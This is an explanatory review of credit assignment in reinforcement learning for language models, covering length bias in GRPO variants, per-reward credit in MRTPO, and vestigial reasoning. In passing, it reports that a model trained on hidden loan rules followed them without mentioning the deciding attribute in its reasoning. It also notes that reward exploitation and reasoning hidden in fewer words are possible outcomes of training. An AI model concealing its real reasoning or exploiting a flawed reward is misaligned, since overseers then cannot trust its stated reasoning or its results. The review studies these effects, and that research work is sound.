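*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with each method, using a right-or-wrong reward. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly. When the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were substantially shorter, as expected from the example, and the researchers report that reasoning performance did not suffer. They found a similar difference in length with a Llama model that had extra mathematical pretraining.

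These results cast doubt on the idea that longer responses during training always indicate better reasoning. They do not fully isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. This second change affects how much hard questions count, and hard questions may also have longer answers.

The same fault existed in PPO software before GRPO. The researchers found that all five open-source PPO implementations they list, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

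*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the length bias mainly to incorrect responses. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the mix of successful and failed responses. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), successes and failures roughly balance in GRPO, so the effect on training is fairly small. GSPO also divides by length, but its clipping removes many more tokens, so the update comes mostly from successful responses, and responses tend to get progressively shorter.

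Later averaging rules remove most of the bias. If the other responses in the example contain 3,000 tokens in total, *DAPO*'s average over the whole group gives a penalty per token of 0.5/3,100 for stopping and 0.5/4,000 for continuing, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.3. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which makes the ratio exactly 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven other methods that do not normalise by length. All of these rules can keep uniform credit, so removing the bias did not require explicit credit assignment.

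*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that responses kept getting longer even with a loss that weights tokens equally. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally. The paper attributes the growth in length to equal token weights giving long responses more credit.

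That explanation is incomplete, because long failures also receive a larger total penalty when tokens are weighted equally. A simpler possibility is that longer attempts succeed slightly more often. If the reward doesn't penalise length, even perfect credit assignment would favour a long response with a small advantage. Developers who want to stop this kind of growth in length have to change the reward, for example by adding a length penalty.

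### Several rewards in one response

Many training tasks combine several rewards. A database query may earn one reward for following the required format, another for running without an error and a third for returning the right data. GDPO, an extension of GRPO, normalises each reward separately within a group and adds the results, but still gives the total to every token.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that when every token is credited with all of a response's rewards, most of the credit a token receives comes from rewards unrelated to it. If a response has ten independent rewards of equal weight and a token affects only one, the other nine account for nine-tenths of the variance in the token's advantage. The unrelated credit cancels on average, but in a single update it can outweigh the relevant credit. In one of their examples, a query selects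 the wrong column, but the rewards for format and for running without an error are large enough that uniform credit reinforces the wrong column too. They derive the general claim from how GDPO works and do not directly measure the proportion of unrelated credit.

Their method, MRTPO, uses the information behind each check to find the relevant tokens. For the right-data reward, this is a reference query. The policy processes its finished response twice, once with the information for all the checks and once with the reference query left out. If the next-token probabilities at position $t$ differ by $q_t$, and the average difference over the response is $\bar q$, that reward's advantage at $t$ gets the weight

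$$w_t = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}.$$

MRTPO gives a token with no measured relevance half of the uniform credit, and a token with three times the average relevance twice the uniform credit. In one response, the query reads from a table called "telefone", but the table in the database is called "phone". MRTPO places much of the penalty on the wrong table name and the selected columns, and most of the format credit on the tags.

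GDPO and MRTPO use the same rewards, so comparing them tests credit assignment specifically. The table gives accuracy averaged over several benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs for database queries and five for instruction following.

| Task and model | Rewards per response | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
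| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Instruction following, Qwen3-4B | 5–13 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B | 5–13 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |

The gain with the 7B query model is the clearest. Shuffling MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, so the benefit depended on finding the right tokens. Using one set of weights for all the rewards combined gave 72.6%, which suggests separating the rewards also helped.

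On tool calling, where each response has two rewards, MRTPO finished at most 1.6 points ahead, but it learned the required format much faster. After ten training steps, a 1.5B model trained with MRTPO used the correct format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. Only a few tags determine the format reward, so uniform credit spreads most of it over tokens that don't affect it.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. MRTPO gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, an instruction-following test with unfamiliar constraints, which fits this conclusion. But the average gains for instruction following, 1.2 and 0.7 points, are smaller than those for database queries, which have fewer rewards. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so varying the number of rewards within one task would be a better test.

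MRTPO increased the time per training step by 10% to 20%. Its results are good evidence that assigning credit explicitly can reduce interference between rewards in models of up to 7 billion parameters. MRTPO does not correct the rewards, and Zhai and colleagues warn that more efficient optimisation also makes a badly specified reward easier to exploit.

### Reasoning that may no longer be useful

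The 3B query model's responses were also 40% shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to MRTPO giving less credit to reasoning that does not affect the query. This fits a broader hypothesis in the online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that models often keep reasoning text because it accompanied success earlier in training, even after it has stopped helping.

The essay builds on an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?*, which used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model simple hidden rules for loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to follow the rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. Changes in how often it mentioned an attribute partly reflected correlations that existed before training. If mentions of the attribute had tended to accompany correct decisions, they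 usually became more frequent after training, and if they had tended to accompany incorrect decisions, they usually became less frequent.

One of the original researchers tested whether the trained model still needed its written reasoning by making it give a recommendation immediately. Its agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The essay concludes that the model could mostly decide without written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

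The evidence for this is mixed. If the rule approves half of the applications, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its lead over guessing. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format and some from losing useful reasoning. Training the model briefly to answer without reasoning would help separate these explanations.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* provides evidence that text can be useful even when it looks useless. According to the abstract, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning. A summary of the study says models became much less accurate when given only the readable parts of their reasoning. This test has the same weakness as the loan experiment, because removing text also creates an unfamiliar input. Among many responses to the same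 question, however, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with performance.

Even if some reasoning is vestigial, uniform credit may not be the main reason it persists. The text may have deserved credit when the model still needed it. Once the model can answer without it, its true advantage is zero, so exact credit would neither reinforce nor remove it. Uniform credit can add random drift, but a reward that ignores length does not train the model to drop harmless text. One commenter on the essay expects a length penalty to eliminate most of the vestigial text. The essay's author agrees that this would probably work, but warns that it could also encourage the model to hide reasoning in fewer words.

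*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding the final answer can raise accuracy while making the answer depend less on the reasoning before it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) attributes flawed reasoning before correct answers to an incomplete reward that covers the answer but not the reasoning.

*RAGEN* gives an example of how a reward can reinforce bad reasoning. An agent solved a puzzle in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, even though the plans it wrote in its first two turns were incoherent. If the plans had no effect on its moves, they did not earn their credit, which should cancel out over many episodes. But if they led to the right moves by accident, they did contribute to success, so even exact credit assignment would reinforce them, and preventing that would require a reward for sound reasoning.

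The experiments on loans and illegible reasoning did not compare different forms of credit assignment under the same reward, so they do not show whether explicit credit assignment would remove useless reasoning. The closest evidence that it might is that MRTPO produced shorter responses, but Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the missing text was useless.
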